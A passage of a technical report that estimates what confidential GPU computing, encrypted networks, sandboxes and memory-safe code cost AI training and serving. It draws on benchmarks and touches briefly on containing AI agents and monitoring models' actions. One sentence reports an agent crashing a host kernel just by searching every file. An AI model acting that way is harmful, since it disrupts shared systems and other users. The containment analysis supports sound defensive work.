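| 43B mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 575 / 520 | 1.11 | 10.0% |

If the 13% penalty held throughout, a 90-day training run would take about 102 days. Asad and Grunseid don't report repeating their training runs, but a difference of nearly 2 seconds in a 14-second step is less likely to be noise than the 1% to 3% losses they measured in serving.

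The paper's headline range for training, 10% to 13%, leaves out the 8-bit run. One summary table labels the range as 16-bit, but the paper's conclusions apply it to eight-GPU training in general. An operator who trains in 8-bit and relies on that range could underestimate the added time by about half.

Asad and Grunseid's explanation for the larger slowdown in 8-bit training doesn't fit their data. They argue that 8-bit arithmetic shortens computation but leaves the traffic between GPUs unchanged, so encryption affects a larger share of a shorter step. But the unprotected 8-bit step was 4% longer than the 16-bit one. The time added by protection also rose from 1.85 to 3.5 seconds, although encrypting the same traffic should have added about the same time in both runs. Something else must account for the additional 1.65 seconds. One possibility is that 8-bit training needs extra small operations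 to convert and rescale numbers, each of which the CPU must submit through the slower encrypted path.

Asad and Grunseid recommend 16-bit arithmetic for confidential training. In their set-up, 16-bit was faster than 8-bit even without protection, so their test can't show how much protection would slow a well-tuned 8-bit run. If 8-bit arithmetic cut the unprotected step to 10 seconds, an added 1.85 seconds would make the step 19% longer, and an added 3.5 seconds would make it 35% longer.

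### Does encrypted traffic explain the whole loss?

Encrypted traffic between GPUs probably doesn't account for the whole training penalty, although Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to that traffic. In their test on four B200s, encryption made an all-reduce take about 1.19 times as long. For that slowdown alone to add 1.85 seconds to the dense model's 16-bit step, the GPUs would have to spend 9.7 of the original 13.95 seconds waiting for transfers. That would leave about 4 seconds for computing, in which each GPU would need to average more than 2,000 trillion operations per second. Yin and Wang measured only 1,574 trillion on a B300 that was doing nothing but large matrix multiplications.

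Slower submissions or the loss of multicast could explain the rest of the slowdown. If the unprotected training run used multicast, the protected run lost more than the bandwidth figures suggest. But losing multicast can't explain much of the mixture-of-experts model's slowdown, because its main traffic is all-to-all exchanges.

Results from Hopper GPUs also suggest another cause. Verma and Drean used Nvidia's NeMo AutoModel software to fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on new data. On eight Hopper H200s, Gemma 4 31B lost 18.0% of its throughput when they updated all the weights. On eight B300s, Llama 3.3 70B lost 21.0%. The H200s don't encrypt NVLink or lose multicast, yet their loss was nearly as large. The models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the link, but it shows that a substantial loss can occur without link encryption.

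They also tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The throughput loss rose to 32.3% on the H200s and 29.7% on the B300s, which are slowdown factors of 1.48 and 1.42. If exchanging encrypted gradients were the main problem, LoRA should have lost less, because its gradients are far smaller. Verma and Drean instead attribute the loss to fixed delays around each step, such as those from submitting work and coordinating the GPUs. LoRA needs most of the same submissions but does less computing, so the delays take up a larger share of its time.

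The LoRA evidence is incomplete because GPUs may also exchange weights or intermediate results during training, and LoRA doesn't necessarily reduce that traffic. Verma and Drean don't specify how they divided the models. They ran each configuration only once with protection and once without, although each result is the median of typically 80 to 100 steps.

The cause of the slowdown affects what developers can improve. Larger batches and fewer submissions reduce the effect of fixed delays, but they don't eliminate the time spent encrypting data that the GPUs have to exchange. Tracing submissions and waiting times during one of the B200 runs would show how much of the slowdown software changes could remove.

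Asad and Grunseid's tests are probably the better guide for training a large model from scratch, since they used Megatron-core, which is designed for that work. The larger slowdowns in fine-tuning matter more to companies that adapt an existing model to private data, for whom confidential computing may be especially useful.

### From one server to thousands of GPUs

All of these measurements come from a single server, while developers train frontier models on many thousands of GPUs. NVIDIA used 8,192 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B for an industry speed benchmark published in June 2026, compared with eight in the B200 tests.

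The one-server results may carry over to work that stays inside each server, such as tensor parallelism. But a large run also has to combine gradients across servers, and confidential mode blocks the direct path between the network card and GPU memory, so the data has to pass through the CPUs and the slow encrypted path. Lee and colleagues expected CPU encryption to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs but didn't test this.

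Newer hardware lets more GPUs communicate without using the ordinary network. VentureBeat says Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, encrypts every bus. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" for the Rubin generation, but this is a general product claim, not a training benchmark. Nvidia's published comparison on the earlier B300 covers only serving. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of confidential training across several servers, so we can't assume that the 11% to 13% slowdown on one B200 server applies to a frontier training run.

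## What does encrypting the network between servers and sites cost?

Encrypting traffic between servers takes about 1% of network capacity when dedicated circuits in the network card or switch handle the encryption. The loss is much larger when the GPUs are in confidential mode, because data can no longer travel directly between a GPU and the network card. Each GPU may then have only about a fifth of the bandwidth that a fast network card offers.

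### Why clusters use RDMA and leave it unencrypted

TCP, the usual way to send data over a network, requires the CPU to handle every packet, whereas RDMA bypasses the CPU. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on servers with 40-gigabit network cards. RDMA cut the delay from 8.95 to 0.74 microseconds and raised throughput from 21.6 to 37.2 gigabits per second.

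Training needs this speed because the GPUs exchange gradients in short, intense bursts and often wait for the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the same nominal bandwidth for TCP and RoCE (RDMA over Ethernet), but calls TCP unsuitable for training on more than 16 GPUs.

Software on the CPU encrypts most internet traffic, but RDMA bypasses the CPU and has no built-in encryption or authentication. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, a report by Lava Labs found that the fast networks in AI data centres are often unencrypted and poorly monitored. That was easier to justify when one organisation controlled every machine on the network than it is when unrelated customers share a cluster.

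Researchers have known about the weakness for years. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) describes ReDMArK, a project that injected false packets into RDMA networks, and sRDMA, a defence that used processors on the network card to encrypt and authenticate traffic. Both influenced the design of newer protocols.

Encrypting in software on the CPU takes a lot of processing power. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022), in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*, report that it used about 0.7% of Google's processing power. An AI server sends far more data than an ordinary one. One with eight 400-gigabit network cards, one per GPU, can send 400 gigabytes per second. At the 13.9 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for one CPU core, encrypting that traffic would occupy 29 cores, and decrypting incoming traffic at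 the same rate would occupy another 29.

Chrapek and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec, a common encryption protocol, from another of their studies. This could mean 90% more time, which would cut throughput by 47%, or 90% less throughput, which would be a tenfold slowdown. Either would rule out IPsec for most training networks unless hardware did the encryption.

### Five ways to encrypt in hardware

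Several protocols let network hardware encrypt at line rate, meaning the full speed of the link. They differ mainly in which machines can still read the data.

MACsec encrypts the connection between two neighbouring devices, such as a server and a switch. Each switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next connection. MACsec therefore protects the data from someone who taps a cable, but not from someone who controls a switch.

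IPsec encrypts data across a whole route, so the switches and routers along the way can't read it. Operators often use it between clusters or data centres. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that IPsec was not designed for the speed and short delays of AI traffic, and that it doesn't identify which job a packet belongs to. The article promotes Rambus, a company that sells hardware designs for MACsec, IPsec and the newer Ultra Ethernet protocol.

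PSP is Google's streamlined alternative to IPsec. A server may have a very large number of connections, and storing a key for each would take up memory on the network card. The receiving card instead computes each key from one master key and a number in the packet, fast enough to keep up with the link, according to a presentation at the networking conference Netdev. PSP relies on the protocol it carries to reject repeated packets.

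Ultra Ethernet, a new network standard for AI clusters, has an optional security layer that encrypts traffic from one network card to another. All the cards working on a job can share one key, which keeps the job separate from others on the same network. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) says each key should encrypt at most 134 million to 24 billion packets, depending on the security assumptions. A 400-gigabit card sending full-size packets would reach those limits in 11 seconds to 33 minutes. Cards can therefore derive new keys as they count packets, without waiting for a central server.

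Cloud providers also build encryption into their own hardware. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes network cards with dedicated encryption circuits. The cards automatically encrypt traffic between compatible machines, and AWS lets customers block unencrypted traffic. Customers have to trust AWS to handle the keys properly.

### Measured speed

The few published measurements suggest that where the encryption runs matters more than which protocol an operator chooses.

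| Source | Where the encryption runs | Speed with encryption | Speed of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) | Programmable network card | About 100 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| *RoCE BALBOA* | 16 CPU cores | 29 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| Bångsbo and colleagues | Switch without encryption circuits | 1.9 Gb/s | 40 Gb/s |

*RoCE BALBOA* describes an open design for an RDMA network card built on a reprogrammable chip. Its encryption circuit adds only 25 nanoseconds of delay and keeps the link at full speed. The paper's comparison with software is not entirely fair, because the 16 CPU cores it used together encrypted only 3.6 gigabytes per second, about a quarter of what Asad and Grunseid got from one newer core. The paper attributes part of the gap to the way its software waits for data to arrive.

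Bångsbo and colleagues tried encrypting traffic in a programmable switch, which would protect many servers without new network cards. Their switch had no encryption circuits, so each packet looped through it ten times for every 16 bytes of data. A 128-byte payload took 80 passes, and a 4,096-byte payload would take 2,560. The system reached only about 5% of the speed of unencrypted RDMA on the same network, though the researchers call it viable for production.

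Both designs use a simple form of AES that encrypts identical blocks of data identically and adds no tag to detect tampering. MACsec, IPsec and Ultra Ethernet normally use AES-GCM, a stronger form that must also calculate this tag, so the 25-nanosecond figure may be too low for them.

Commercial hardware can reach line rate with stronger encryption, at least according to its makers. Data Center Dynamics' *Intel and Google Cloud jointly launch data center accelerator chip* reports that PSP encrypts the 200-gigabit networking on Google's C3 cloud machines at line rate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* says AES-GCM can support terabits per second. However, *RoCE BALBOA* reports that the encryption circuits on Nvidia's BlueField network cards could not encrypt fast enough to fill the cards' links, so operators should test the card they plan to buy.

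### How much capacity the extra bytes take

Encrypting network traffic means sending extra data, however fast the hardware is. MACsec adds a header of 8 or 16 bytes and normally a 16-byte tag, for a total of up to 32 bytes per packet. Those 32 bytes are 0.8% of a 4,096-byte payload and 12.5% of a 256-byte one.

The loss of throughput is slightly smaller, because unencrypted packets also carry headers. Bångsbo and colleagues count 58 bytes of headers on a RoCE packet. On a full link:

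throughput loss = 32 / (payload + 58 + 32)

This gives 0.8% for a 4,096-byte payload and 9.2% for a 256-byte one. Ultra Ethernet's tag and packet counter take up 24 bytes, slightly less than MACsec's maximum.

The lower figure applies to most AI traffic. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) puts the messages that GPUs exchange during decode at 8 kibibytes to 1 mebibyte, enough to fill at least two 4,096-byte packets. Gradient exchanges are usually much larger. The loss also affects only the time that GPUs spend waiting for the network. If that wait takes up a fifth of a training step, the extra bytes lengthen the step by less than 0.2%.

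### Confidential GPUs lose the direct path

On an unprotected server, a feature called GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card read and write GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks it completely. Data then has to go through the CPU on both servers:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer.
2. The CPU decrypts it into the confidential virtual machine's private memory.
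3. The CPU encrypts it again for the network and copies it to another shared buffer, because the network card can't read private memory either.
4. The network card sends it, and the receiving server carries out the same steps in reverse.

The two CPUs perform four cryptographic operations for each piece of data, where an unprotected transfer needs none.

Line-rate encryption in the network card can't replace the third step, because the host can read the shared buffer before the card encrypts anything. Relying on the card alone would expose the data to the host software that confidential computing is meant to keep out. Ultra Ethernet's security layer has the same limit, since it covers only the network and leaves the host's memory to other mechanisms. Faster network encryption therefore won't bring the overhead of confidential clusters down to a low level until the GPU and network card can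 trust each other directly.

Unprotected servers sometimes lack a direct path between the GPU and the network card too. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) explains that Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, then stages the data in CPU memory. NCCL uses pinned memory for this when it communicates over TCP, but pinning doesn't speed up the copy in a confidential virtual machine. The data takes the same encrypted path as any other copy, at about 10 gigabytes per second, while a 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 gigabytes per second.

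Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers. The closest published figure comes from Chrapek and colleagues, who say that going through the CPU limits confidential H100s to 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without protection. They cite Yang and colleagues, who measured about 3 gigabytes per second between CPU and GPU. The figure is therefore probably the limit of the CPU-GPU connection, not a measurement between two servers, and it is out of date for Blackwell.

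The limit could also be higher than 10 gigabytes per second, since several processes together reached 34 to 40 on Yin and Wang's B300. A communication library that worked this way might come close to the network card's speed if the CPUs had enough spare cores to encrypt the network traffic as well.

### Training on several servers

A rough calculation shows what the detour could do to training. Suppose a developer trains Asad and Grunseid's 41-billion-parameter dense model on many eight-GPU servers, with tensor parallelism inside each server and data parallelism across them. Each GPU then holds about 5.1 billion weights, whose gradients take up 10.25 gigabytes in 16-bit form. In a ring all-reduce across n servers:

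data sent per GPU = 2 × 10.25 × (n − 1)/n ≈ 20.5 gigabytes for large n

This takes 0.4 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second and 2.05 seconds at 10. It could take about 3 seconds if one CPU core has to handle both the outgoing and incoming data for each GPU.

This delay lengthens the step only to the extent that it doesn't overlap with computation. On one server, the protected step took 15.8 seconds, compared with 13.95 without protection. If the GPUs can keep computing while gradients cross the network, the extra 2 seconds may add nothing to the step, and the slowdown factor stays at 1.13. If they have to wait, the step takes nearly 17.9 seconds and the factor rises to 1.28. Copies block in confidential mode, so software written for unprotected GPUs may well lose the overlap.

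The same delay would slow shorter steps proportionally more. Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts model had a protected step of only 2.4 seconds. If it had a similar amount of gradient data to exchange, an exposed 2-second exchange would nearly double the step time. Adding servers to finish a training run sooner often shortens the step too, because each server processes fewer examples.

Tensor parallelism across servers would be a poor choice on confidential GPUs because each of its frequent exchanges would have to wait for two CPUs. The desktop-cluster benchmark gives only a rough idea of the effect on small messages. All-reduces of the size used in decode took substantially longer when its two machines communicated over TCP than over RDMA, but the test involved no encryption, and the TCP runs used one cable while the RDMA runs used four links.

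### Serving with prefill and decode on different machines

Many operators run prefill and decode on separate GPUs so they can choose the number and type for each phase. The prefill GPU has to send the KV cache to the decode GPU before the rest of the answer can start. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) notes that this transfer takes up more of the time to first token as prompts get longer. Early systems sent the cache through CPU memory on both machines. GPUDirect RDMA removed those two stops, but confidential mode brings them back and adds encryption at each.

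The transfer can be slow even without protection. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) tested vLLM on one server with eight AMD GPUs, four for each phase. On average, moving the cache reduced throughput by a factor of 1.4 and increased time to first token by a factor of 1.9. The slowdown was greatest for short prompts, because there was less computation to overlap with the transfer.

The 1.1 gibibytes of cached prompt in Yin and Wang's restore test would cross a 400-gigabit network in 24 milliseconds. Through the encrypted path, the same data would take 118 milliseconds to leave the first GPU and another 118 to enter the second, or 236 in total if the two stages don't overlap. The real delay could be longer if these large copies also hold up the scheduler's small ones, as Yin and Wang think happened in that test.

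An operator can avoid the detour by keeping both phases in one server. The cache then crosses NVLink, where Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two confidential GPUs, so the same transfer takes little more than 2 milliseconds. But each server then has to divide its eight GPUs between the two phases, which makes it harder to match capacity to demand.

### Links between sites

Some companies train one model across several data centres, because a single site can't supply enough power or cooling. Microsoft, for example, connects its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables (Guo and Tomlinson). These cables run outside the company's buildings, where an attacker can reach them more easily.

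The network protocols described above can also protect such links. Broadcom (2026) lists MACsec and PSP among the security options for its AI networking hardware, which includes chips for connections of 1 to 100 kilometres. Stricter designs use inline encryptors, which are separate devices at each end of a link that encrypt all the traffic on it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for two inline encryptors in series, made by different suppliers. The data is encrypted twice, so a flaw or hidden weakness in one product doesn't expose it. Each device must also meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption hardware that includes protection against physical tampering. The document is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies on defences against the most capable states.

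Public figures for the capacity and delay of certified encryptors are hard to find, but the delay is unlikely to matter much for training. Light takes about 500 microseconds to travel through 100 kilometres of fibre. If each of the four devices on the route added 10 microseconds (an invented figure), the trip would take 40 microseconds, or 8%, longer, while a training step lasts seconds. The extra bytes also use little capacity. If each layer of encryption added 32 bytes to each packet, as MACsec can, the two layers would use 1.5% of the capacity with full-size packets.

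Capacity is the more serious problem. If two sites train a model with a trillion weights and exchange 16-bit gradients at every step, each site has to send about 2 terabytes per step. That takes 40 seconds through a single 400-gigabit-per-second encryptor, or 1.6 seconds over 25 parallel encrypted links. With two encryptors in series at each end of every link, the 25 links need 100 devices. The second encryptor in each pair doesn't halve the speed, because both can work on different packets at the same time. The main cost is therefore buying and running enough certified devices, and any shortfall in capacity leaves GPUs waiting at both sites.

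Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryptors in series can protect a long link against the most capable states. If the encryptors can't, companies would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks. The draft suggests, as a speculative option, running reinforcement learning at separate sites that exchange gradients once a day by physical delivery.

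## What do sandboxes and memory-safe software cost?

Sandboxes, which confine hostile code that encryption can't stop, add little time to most long GPU computations. They can delay AI agents and reinforcement learning, which start thousands of short-lived environments, but most of the measured delay comes from copying files and queuing rather than from isolation. Memory-safe code slows ordinary servers by well under 1%. Published memory-safety checkers for GPUs slow programs by about 2% to 19%, and none is in routine production use.

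### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

A program must ask the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, and each request is called a system call. Containers give each program its own view of the machine's files and processes, and cap its share of processor time and memory. But all containers on a machine use the same kernel, so a kernel bug can let a program escape its container or crash the others. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that crashed a kernel just by searching every file on the system. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company where most of them work, runs its containers inside larger virtual machines as a second barrier.

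gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, puts another kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, reimplements Linux in the memory-safe language Go. gVisor handles the program's system calls there and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker would have to take over the Sentry and then attack the host from inside it.

MicroVMs are small virtual machines, each with its own kernel, that the processor's hardware isolates from the host. AWS's Firecracker runs microVMs, and Kata Containers lets operators run ordinary containers inside them. MicroVMs protect the host from the program running inside them, which is the opposite of what confidential virtual machines do.

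### Start-up, memory and system calls

*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about a competing product called Edera, measured start-up times of 0.57 seconds for an ordinary Docker container, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata and 2.4 for Firecracker. Other sources, such as *The Computer System Trail* (2026), often give Firecracker's boot time as about 125 milliseconds, which covers only the virtual machine and not the container inside it.

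Operators can avoid most of this time by restoring a saved copy of a running environment. In a test reported in *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a microVM system restored a small environment in 0.08 seconds, while Amazon's own service took 2.18 seconds to create a somewhat larger container. Larger copies take longer to restore. *Readie* (2026) found a fixed 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 500-megabyte copy takes almost 1.9 seconds. *DeltaBox* (2026), a research system, cuts the restore time to a few milliseconds by keeping frozen processes in memory and duplicating them, although the frozen processes take up memory.

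Firecracker itself uses only about 3 megabytes of memory per virtual machine, but the kernel and cached files inside each one take up more. DeepSeek has run up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine, though the workloads differ, so the fourfold gap doesn't measure overhead alone. Huang and colleagues identify two sources of wasted memory. The host and the microVM can each keep a copy of the same file in memory, and memory that a microVM no longer uses doesn't automatically return to the host. Sharing the cached files cut peak memory use by 40%, but peak CPU load rose from 27% to 41%.

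This waste matters mainly to operators who promise their sandboxes more memory than the machine has, which Amazon doesn't do. Its standard sandbox reserves 8 gibibytes, and in a sample of 198 sandboxes the programs used an average of 1.9% of their reserved memory. A microVM's extra memory would fit easily in the unused part.

System calls are gVisor's weak point. In an account of its use at the Chinese company Ant, gVisor (2021) reported that intercepting a call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 for a normal Linux call. At that rate, a program that makes a million calls takes about 0.7 seconds longer. The 800-nanosecond figure predates gVisor's 2023 change of default interception method. The earlier default, ptrace, hands each call to a separate monitoring program, and *SysComb* (2026) measured 2,700 to 12,000 nanoseconds per call for methods of this kind.

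The interception method affects speed more than any other setting, according to gVisor's *Production guide*. For physical machines, the guide recommends KVM, which uses the processor's virtualisation features. Inside a rented virtual machine, the newer default, Systrap, is often faster, according to gVisor's *Platform Guide*. Programs in a microVM avoid this interception because they call their own kernel directly.

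File access also slows down. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that, in a deployment of healthcare agents on gVisor, reading files in sequence took roughly 20% to 40% longer and opening a network connection took an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds. Neither delay mattered much to users, because each request to the language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. File tests are easy to get wrong. A user on gVisor's mailing list found gVisor five to six times faster than an ordinary container, and Koopmans (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, replied that something must be wrong with the test.

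Sources disagree about whether sandboxes slow memory access. gVisor's *Performance Guide* says that gVisor adds no overhead to memory access once the program has set up the memory, but *Goldilocks Isolation* measured noticeably slower memory copying with both gVisor and Firecracker. The set-up goes through gVisor's Sentry, so a test that includes it would show a slowdown even if the guide is right.

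### Why a long GPU computation barely notices

A training program makes most of its system calls at the start, when it opens files and sets up memory. After that, CUDA programs normally send work to the GPU without a system call, by writing to memory the driver has already prepared. The sandbox does not intercept the arithmetic the GPU then does.

Suppose a 14-second training step includes 10,000 system calls, and gVisor adds 730 nanoseconds to each. The step takes 7 milliseconds longer, or 0.05%. A 4.5-millisecond decode step is more sensitive, and would take 1.6% longer if the GPU had to wait for 100 such calls. These call counts are invented, but the program would need to make far more calls before intercepting them slowed it seriously.

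Few measurements include GPUs. The infrastructure company Cedana tested software that intercepts a program's calls to the GPU, which causes a similar kind of delay to sandboxing, though the software isn't a sandbox. Cedana's *GPU Interposing and Performance* reports that the software added 1.3% to the duration of a longer training run with a 120-million-parameter model on an Nvidia L4. The overhead per training step seemed to grow with model size, so the figure may not hold for large models.

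*MaLV-OS* (2025) compared a virtual machine that had direct access to the GPUs with a physical server restricted to the same number of processors and the same amount of memory. Across a set of standard training tests on one to eight GPUs, the virtual machine's overhead averaged 13%. It was highest for jobs in which the CPU prepares a lot of data, such as image segmentation. Text needs much less preparation, so the overhead may be smaller for language models. The paper proposes a new operating-system design to remove this overhead, which gives its researchers a reason to emphasise it.

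An operator who now runs without virtual machines would see that 13% slowdown on top of the slowdown from confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid's unprotected baseline already ran in a virtual machine, so their figures don't include the slowdown from virtualization. If both slowdowns applied in full to a dense training run, the combined slowdown would be a factor of 1.13 × 1.13, or about 1.28. Comparable tests of gVisor or Kata on recent data-centre GPUs are hard to find.

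Starting a GPU server takes so long that the choice of sandbox hardly affects the total. *Reuse or Reload*, a test by the software company Union.ai, ran 500 questions through a 7B model on one L4 GPU in ten batches. The job took 404 seconds when one container stayed running and 1,665 seconds when each batch started a new one. The two runs used different management software, but if restarts caused the whole difference, each of the nine extra starts took about 140 seconds. Using Firecracker instead of Docker adds less than 2 seconds to a container's start.

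Most of that start-up time may not involve the container. *Dissecting LLM Container Cold-Start* (robcronin, 2026) reports a Microsoft test in which removing compression from the container's files made a server start 1.35 times as fast with llama.cpp, a lightweight serving program. With vLLM, the server started only 1.02 times as fast, because vLLM spends most of its start-up time on its own preparation.

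### Reinforcement learning needs thousands of sandboxes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. When the task is to fix software, every attempt needs its own copy of the code and a safe environment to run commands in. Even a small experiment in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), on one eight-GPU server, used 128 environments per model update, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. A single DeepSeek job can request up to 32,000 environments.

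Suppose a developer wants to keep N environments running and replaces each one when its task ends. Then:

share of environment time lost = start-up time / (start-up time + task length)

new environments per second = N / (start-up time + task length)

The table uses 10,000 environments and two task lengths. The longer one, 17.4 minutes, is the median lifetime of DeepSeek's containers. The start-up times for Docker and Firecracker come from *Goldilocks Isolation*. The table also uses the median start-up time that Yan and colleagues measured when a machine had to download the task's files first.

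| Start-up time | One-minute tasks: time lost | New environments per second | 17.4-minute tasks: time lost | New environments per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 s (Docker) | 0.9% | 165 | 0.05% | 9.6 |
| 2.4 s (Firecracker) | 3.8% | 160 | 0.2% | 9.6 |
| 17.4 s (files not yet on the machine) | 22.5% | 129 | 1.6% | 9.4 |

For long tasks, even the slowest start adds less than 2% to the running time. For one-minute tasks, the bigger problem is how many new environments can start per second. Amazon's service took 308 seconds to deliver 10,000 environments requested at once, an average of 32 per second. At that rate, only about 2,000 one-minute environments could run at a time, however many processors were free. DeepSeek's platform can start more than 5,000 per second, so the limit depends on the management software.

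Bursts slow training more if it has to wait for the slowest attempt. With a 308-second queue, a batch of 10,000 one-minute tasks takes 368 seconds instead of 62, almost six times as long. With 17.4-minute tasks, the batch takes 29% longer. Many developers therefore train asynchronously, so the model learns from finished attempts while others are still running.

### Where the waiting comes from

Yan and colleagues used Amazon's records to measure how much of the delay reaches the GPUs. They traced 3,734 asynchronous training steps and identified the attempt that had kept each one waiting. Getting a sandbox for that attempt took at most 0.9% of the time, and getting the second, clean sandbox needed to test the model's work took 4.5% to 6.8%.

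These were ordinary containers, so the figures measure the delay from using environments at all, not the added delay from strong isolation. Fetching the second sandbox typically took 6.2 seconds. If a microVM added 1.8 seconds, the difference between Docker and Firecracker, and the waits grew in proportion, training steps would take roughly 1% to 2% longer. Amazon's rules for blocking unwanted network traffic already add 1.5 seconds to each start.

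Slower file access could matter more than slower starts. Running the tests took 8% to 11% of step time when Amazon ran one set of tests and 38% when it ran two. If a sandbox made the tests take 20% longer, steps would take about 2% longer with one set and 8% longer with two. This estimate is pessimistic because tests don't spend all their time reading files.

Downloading a task's files slows startup more than isolation does. Amazon's containers started in 4.1 seconds when the files were already on the machine, compared with the 17.4 seconds in the table. At DeepSeek, a test with 8,192 containers took about 35 minutes when each container fetched only the data it used, and 1.71 times as long when each one downloaded everything first. Programs typically read only 4% to 13% of the data.

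Keeping sandboxes ready in advance shortens the wait but ties up machines. Amazon's pool of ready sandboxes cut the wait for the second sandbox from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds, but reserved 2.46 times as much processor time. Three pairs of training runs didn't show a clear speed-up once training had started. Sandboxes created on demand cost Amazon only 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs they served, so some operators may still find the extra machines worthwhile.

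*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026), a study by employees of Daytona, a company that sells sandboxes, compared four ways of hosting an environment, from plain containers to full cloud virtual machines. Start-up times differed by up to a factor of 110, but the study emphasises delays that repeat with every action. For attempts with 150 actions, the total was 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 on the slowest, a difference of 5,316 machine-hours over a million attempts.

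That total excludes the time the model takes to respond. In Amazon's traces, sandboxes sat idle for 74% to 91% of their running time, waiting for the model. The 19-second difference adds less than 2% to a 17.4-minute attempt. It still uses machine time, but it leaves GPUs idle only when no other attempts are ready.

### What companies run in production

All three kinds of sandbox are in production, and overhead is only one reason for choosing between them. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for reinforcement learning. Its engineers Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) explain in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that they chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary virtual machines, while microVMs need physical servers. Some cloud machines do allow one virtual machine to run inside another, however, and Amazon tested a microVM system this way.

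According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, gVisor also isolates code that the company's chatbot runs on Anthropic's servers. Its desktop agent, Cowork, uses a full virtual machine on the customer's computer. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure during start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent out, so that the virtual machine contained only the code the agent executes.

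The technology news site The Stack reports that OpenAI uses microVMs because an attacker who compromised gVisor might then attack the host. AWS runs its Lambda and Fargate services on Firecracker, and *SideKernel* (2026) names E2B and Vercel among the companies that use it for AI agents. DeepSeek uses Firecracker for security-sensitive tasks and containers for most software engineering.

Amazon's training service still relies on plain containers that share a kernel, and the model's code runs inside them with administrator rights. Yan and colleagues point out that microVMs would need physical servers or nested virtual machines, and that gVisor only partly supports the network filter they use. They don't claim their sandboxes would stop a malicious neighbour.

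Compatibility problems can be a bigger drawback of sandboxes than lost speed. Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 software tasks in both gVisor and ordinary containers. Before they fixed any bugs, 85.2% passed in gVisor and 86.8% in containers. After the fixes, gVisor's pass rate was 86.9%. In training, a correct answer that failed because of gVisor would teach the model that the answer was wrong. One of the bugs also made a common terminal program use 97% of a processor core while idle. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 6,144 GPUs. The model's developers also started with gVisor but moved some of their more complex tasks to Kata because of similar compatibility problems.

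The largest reported loss is research time. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI began requiring stronger sandboxes for code that its models write. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. Two weeks would lengthen a 90-day run by 16%, far more than any estimate above for microVMs. The pause also gave OpenAI time to extend its monitoring of models' actions. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

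### Memory-safe code on the host

Sandboxes, drivers and serving programs can contain memory errors. C and C++ normally let a program access memory outside a block or use a block it has already released.

Rust prevents these errors mostly before the program runs. Its compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, and adds a runtime check where it can't prove that a memory access stays within its block. Unlike Go, Rust doesn't need a background process to clean up unused memory. Developers can still switch off some protections in sections marked unsafe. Firecracker and part of DeepSeek's system for loading sandbox files are written in Rust, so AI clusters already run memory-safe code in production.

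Companies with large amounts of C++ can add checks without rewriting it. Google hardened the standard C++ library so that common operations check that a position is valid before using it. In 2024 it reported an average slowdown of 0.30% across its services. The checks catch access outside a block of memory but not the use of memory the program has already released.

The effect on AI work should be smaller still, because the GPU does most of the computation. If the GPU spends 2 milliseconds of a 20-millisecond decode step waiting for the CPU, a 0.3% slowdown of the CPU's code adds 6 microseconds, or 0.03%. Even a 10% slowdown would add only 1%. The main drawback of moving to Rust is therefore the engineering work, not lost throughput.

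### Checking memory access on the GPU

GPU code is harder to protect without slowing it down. Thousands of threads read and write memory at once, and checking each access uses the same processors and memory as the computation.

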